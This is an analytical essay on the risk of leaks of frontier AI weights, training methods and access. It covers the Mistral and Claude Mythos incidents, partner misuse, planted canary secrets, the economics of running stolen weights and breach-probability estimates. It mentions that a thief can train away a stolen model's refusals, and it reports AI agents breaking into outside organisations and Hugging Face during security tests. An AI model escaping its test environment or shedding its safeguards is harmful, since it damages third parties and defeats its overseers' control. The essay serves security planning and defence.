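In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French lab, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of one of its old models. By then anyone could download the copy. The leak shows that one person with legitimate access can make a model public, although the customer was not a strategic partner and the model was not Mistral's best.

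A leak of access is easier to reverse than a leak of weights. In April 2026, members of a private Discord group were regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One member apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from data stolen from Mercor, a supplier to several labs. After the group demonstrated Mythos live to Bloomberg, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it may have learned of the access from the press. The company said it had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's environment. Because the group never held the weights, Anthropic could end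 its access by closing accounts and changing addresses.

If a partner's engineer describes a training shortcut to a friend at another lab, the partner probably won't know there is a leak to report.

### The partner exceeds its rights

When a partner misuses a lab's technology, some of the partner's staff know from the start. The contract may require the partner to report the breach, but the managers who would have to report it are often the ones who benefit from it. The lab is more likely to hear of it from an auditor or a former employee. For example, Microsoft's unapproved test of an early GPT-4 in India became public about two years later because a former OpenAI researcher described it.

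Planted information can help a lab discover a leak sooner. The security firm Dragos exposed leaks at AI providers in 2026 by putting a different fake secret in each prompt, so any use of a secret proved that somebody had read that prompt. Some of the leaks came from break-ins, but several resellers could view and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and people were still using the planted secrets months later, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

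A lab could do something similar by giving each partner a slightly different false detail, such as an invented experimental result, and watching for it in the partner's papers and code. But engineers who waste a week on a false result will trust the lab less.

Misuse by a partner is easier to stop than a leak to strangers, because the lab knows whom to sue. But the partner keeps the benefit of any model it has already trained with a misused method, unless it withdraws that model.

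### What a thief can do with weights

A thief can use stolen weights on the first day, given enough chips. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At four bits each they take up

*2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes*

If each chip has 200 GB of memory, the model fits on seven chips, and a server with eight has 200 GB left for users' conversations. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, the server would cost about $29,000 a month, which a criminal group could afford. Serving millions of people would take thousands of such chips. A hardware shortage therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model much more than whether the thief can use it at all.

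The lab also can't block dangerous requests to a stolen model or ban its users, and the thief can train away most of the model's refusals.

The lab would probably lose few sales directly, since few established businesses would knowingly buy a stolen model. It would lose more if a competitor studied the weights or distilled the model into one of its own.

### How long a secret keeps its value

Stolen weights lose value as others release equally good models for free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher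 than the leading model's.

A rough estimate of a thief's remaining advantage, in months, is

*R = L − a − d*

where *L* is the lag, *a* is the model's age when the thief takes it, and *d* is the time the thief needs to get it running. If a thief takes a two-month-old model and needs a month to run it, a four-month lag leaves one month and a six-month lag leaves three. An unreleased model is worth more. If the theft happens two months before release, *a* is −2, and the four-month lag leaves five months.

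Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and labs don't always release their best models. Epoch measured the age of the frontier models that today's open models match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long open models will take to match today's frontier. Epoch's estimate predicts how long a new secret will last only if open developers keep up their pace.

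The commercial lag is a poor guide to danger, because a model that can find security flaws doesn't get worse at it when its owner releases a better one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model well behind the frontier, turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If someone steals a strong cyber model, attackers get it during the months when defenders had expected to have sole access.

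The lag is also longer for cyber skills. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a gap of four to seven months for the best open model of June, down from six to ten months in earlier measurements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). General benchmarks don't measure those cyber capabilities, so the release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate. Epoch's later estimate falls within his range.

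A stolen model adds little danger once a freely available model can do the same damage. For cyber attacks, a leak therefore mostly brings the danger forward, by perhaps half a year at current rates. A leak could matter for much longer if developers of open models deliberately leave out an ability, for example by removing dangerous biology from their training data. The stolen model might then be the only widely available one with that ability.

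### What methods and plans are worth

The value of a stolen training recipe depends on the thief's computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A list of Anthropic's failed experiments would save such companies some of their scarce compute, but they would still need enough chips for the final training run. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*.

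Cloud companies have the chips to use a lab's methods, so the methods may be worth most to the partners that already have the best access to them. But a criminal group would gain far more from the weights.

There is no good measure of how long a method stays secret. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that rivals eventually identify and copy each advance. Epoch's four-month figure measures how long a level of performance stays exclusive. Rivals may reach that level without the original method, which could still make the next model cheaper.

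| Asset | What the thief still needs | How long it stays valuable | What the lab can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model on sale | A server or more, depending on the number of users | Months; longer for rare dangerous abilities | Nothing, if the copy is readable |
| Weights of an unreleased model | The same | Longer, because the lead has not started to shrink | Nothing, if the copy is readable |
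| Training recipe | Skilled staff and enough chips for a training run | Unknown; possibly several generations | Future use by a known partner |
| Hardware and release plans | Time to react | Until the product comes out, or the plan changes | Little, except by changing the plan |
| Login details and keys | Nothing | Until the owner replaces them | Nearly all further access |

### The risk from several copies

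Each additional holder gives a thief another place to try. As an illustration, suppose that a lab and four partners hold readable copies of the same model, and that each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)*

where *p* is the yearly chance for one holder, *n* is the number of holders and *T* is the number of years. Five holders give about 9.6% in one year and 26% over three. For a single holder the figures are 2% and 5.9%.

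The 2% is made up, and there isn't enough public information to replace it with a better number. Microsoft has held copies of OpenAI's models for about six years. If Amazon and Google have each held Claude for about three, that makes a combined 12 years without a publicly known leak of weights. Even if there were no secret leaks either, the yearly chance per partner could be as high as 22%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of going 12 years without a leak.

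The result also changes with how the risks are distributed.

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| Five holders at 2%, independent | 9.6% |
| Five holders at 2%, with about half of the risk from one shared cause | 5.9% |
| Four holders at 1% and one at 6% | 9.7% |
| The same, after the weakest holder improves to 1% | 4.9% |
| Five holders at 2%, three of which rely on an outside host with its own 2% risk | 14.9% |

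A shared cause is a single flaw that exposes every copy, such as a flaw in the program that decrypts the weights at all five sites. If each holder's risk stays the same, a shared cause makes a year with at least one breach less likely, because breaches tend to happen together. But when they do, the lab may have no safe site to move its model to. Many AI companies depend on the same software. Thieves broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack on LiteLLM among many failures from a few weeks of late 2026.

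Unequal security barely changes the total risk here, but it affects where money is best spent. Bringing the weakest holder up to the level of the others would halve the risk, while making one of the stronger holders perfectly secure would lower it only from 9.7% to 8.8%.

The number of contracts may understate the number of places a thief can try. The later attack on Fireworks, for example, came through Fireworks' own cloud provider. One breach can also lead to another. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks an access key. The attacker used that key to copy stored data, found more login details in it, and then put a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

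### Whether the partner is the weaker holder

The Board's findings on Microsoft don't imply that a lab would do better alone. The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Robert Joyce, a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. The large cloud companies also have decades of experience in guarding buildings, vetting staff and defending against state-backed attackers, which a lab founded in 2015 or 2021 can't have.

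The labs' own record in 2026 is poor. Starting in April, Claude models broke into outside organisations during security tests because a wrong setting left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found out only in July, when it checked its tests after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, who said many specialists would see the failure as "sloppy". The errors concerned test environments, not stored weights, but a company that misses intrusions by its own models for three months might also miss a theft of weights.

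Storing a model with a more secure partner lowers the total risk of a leak only if the partner's copy replaces a less secure one. Suppose the yearly risk of a leak is 4% at the lab and 1% at the partner. Keeping a copy at each gives a total risk of about 5%, compared with 1% if the partner holds the only copy. A lab that already trains and stores its models in the partner's data centre may be able to avoid a second copy if its researchers can work on the model there without downloading it.
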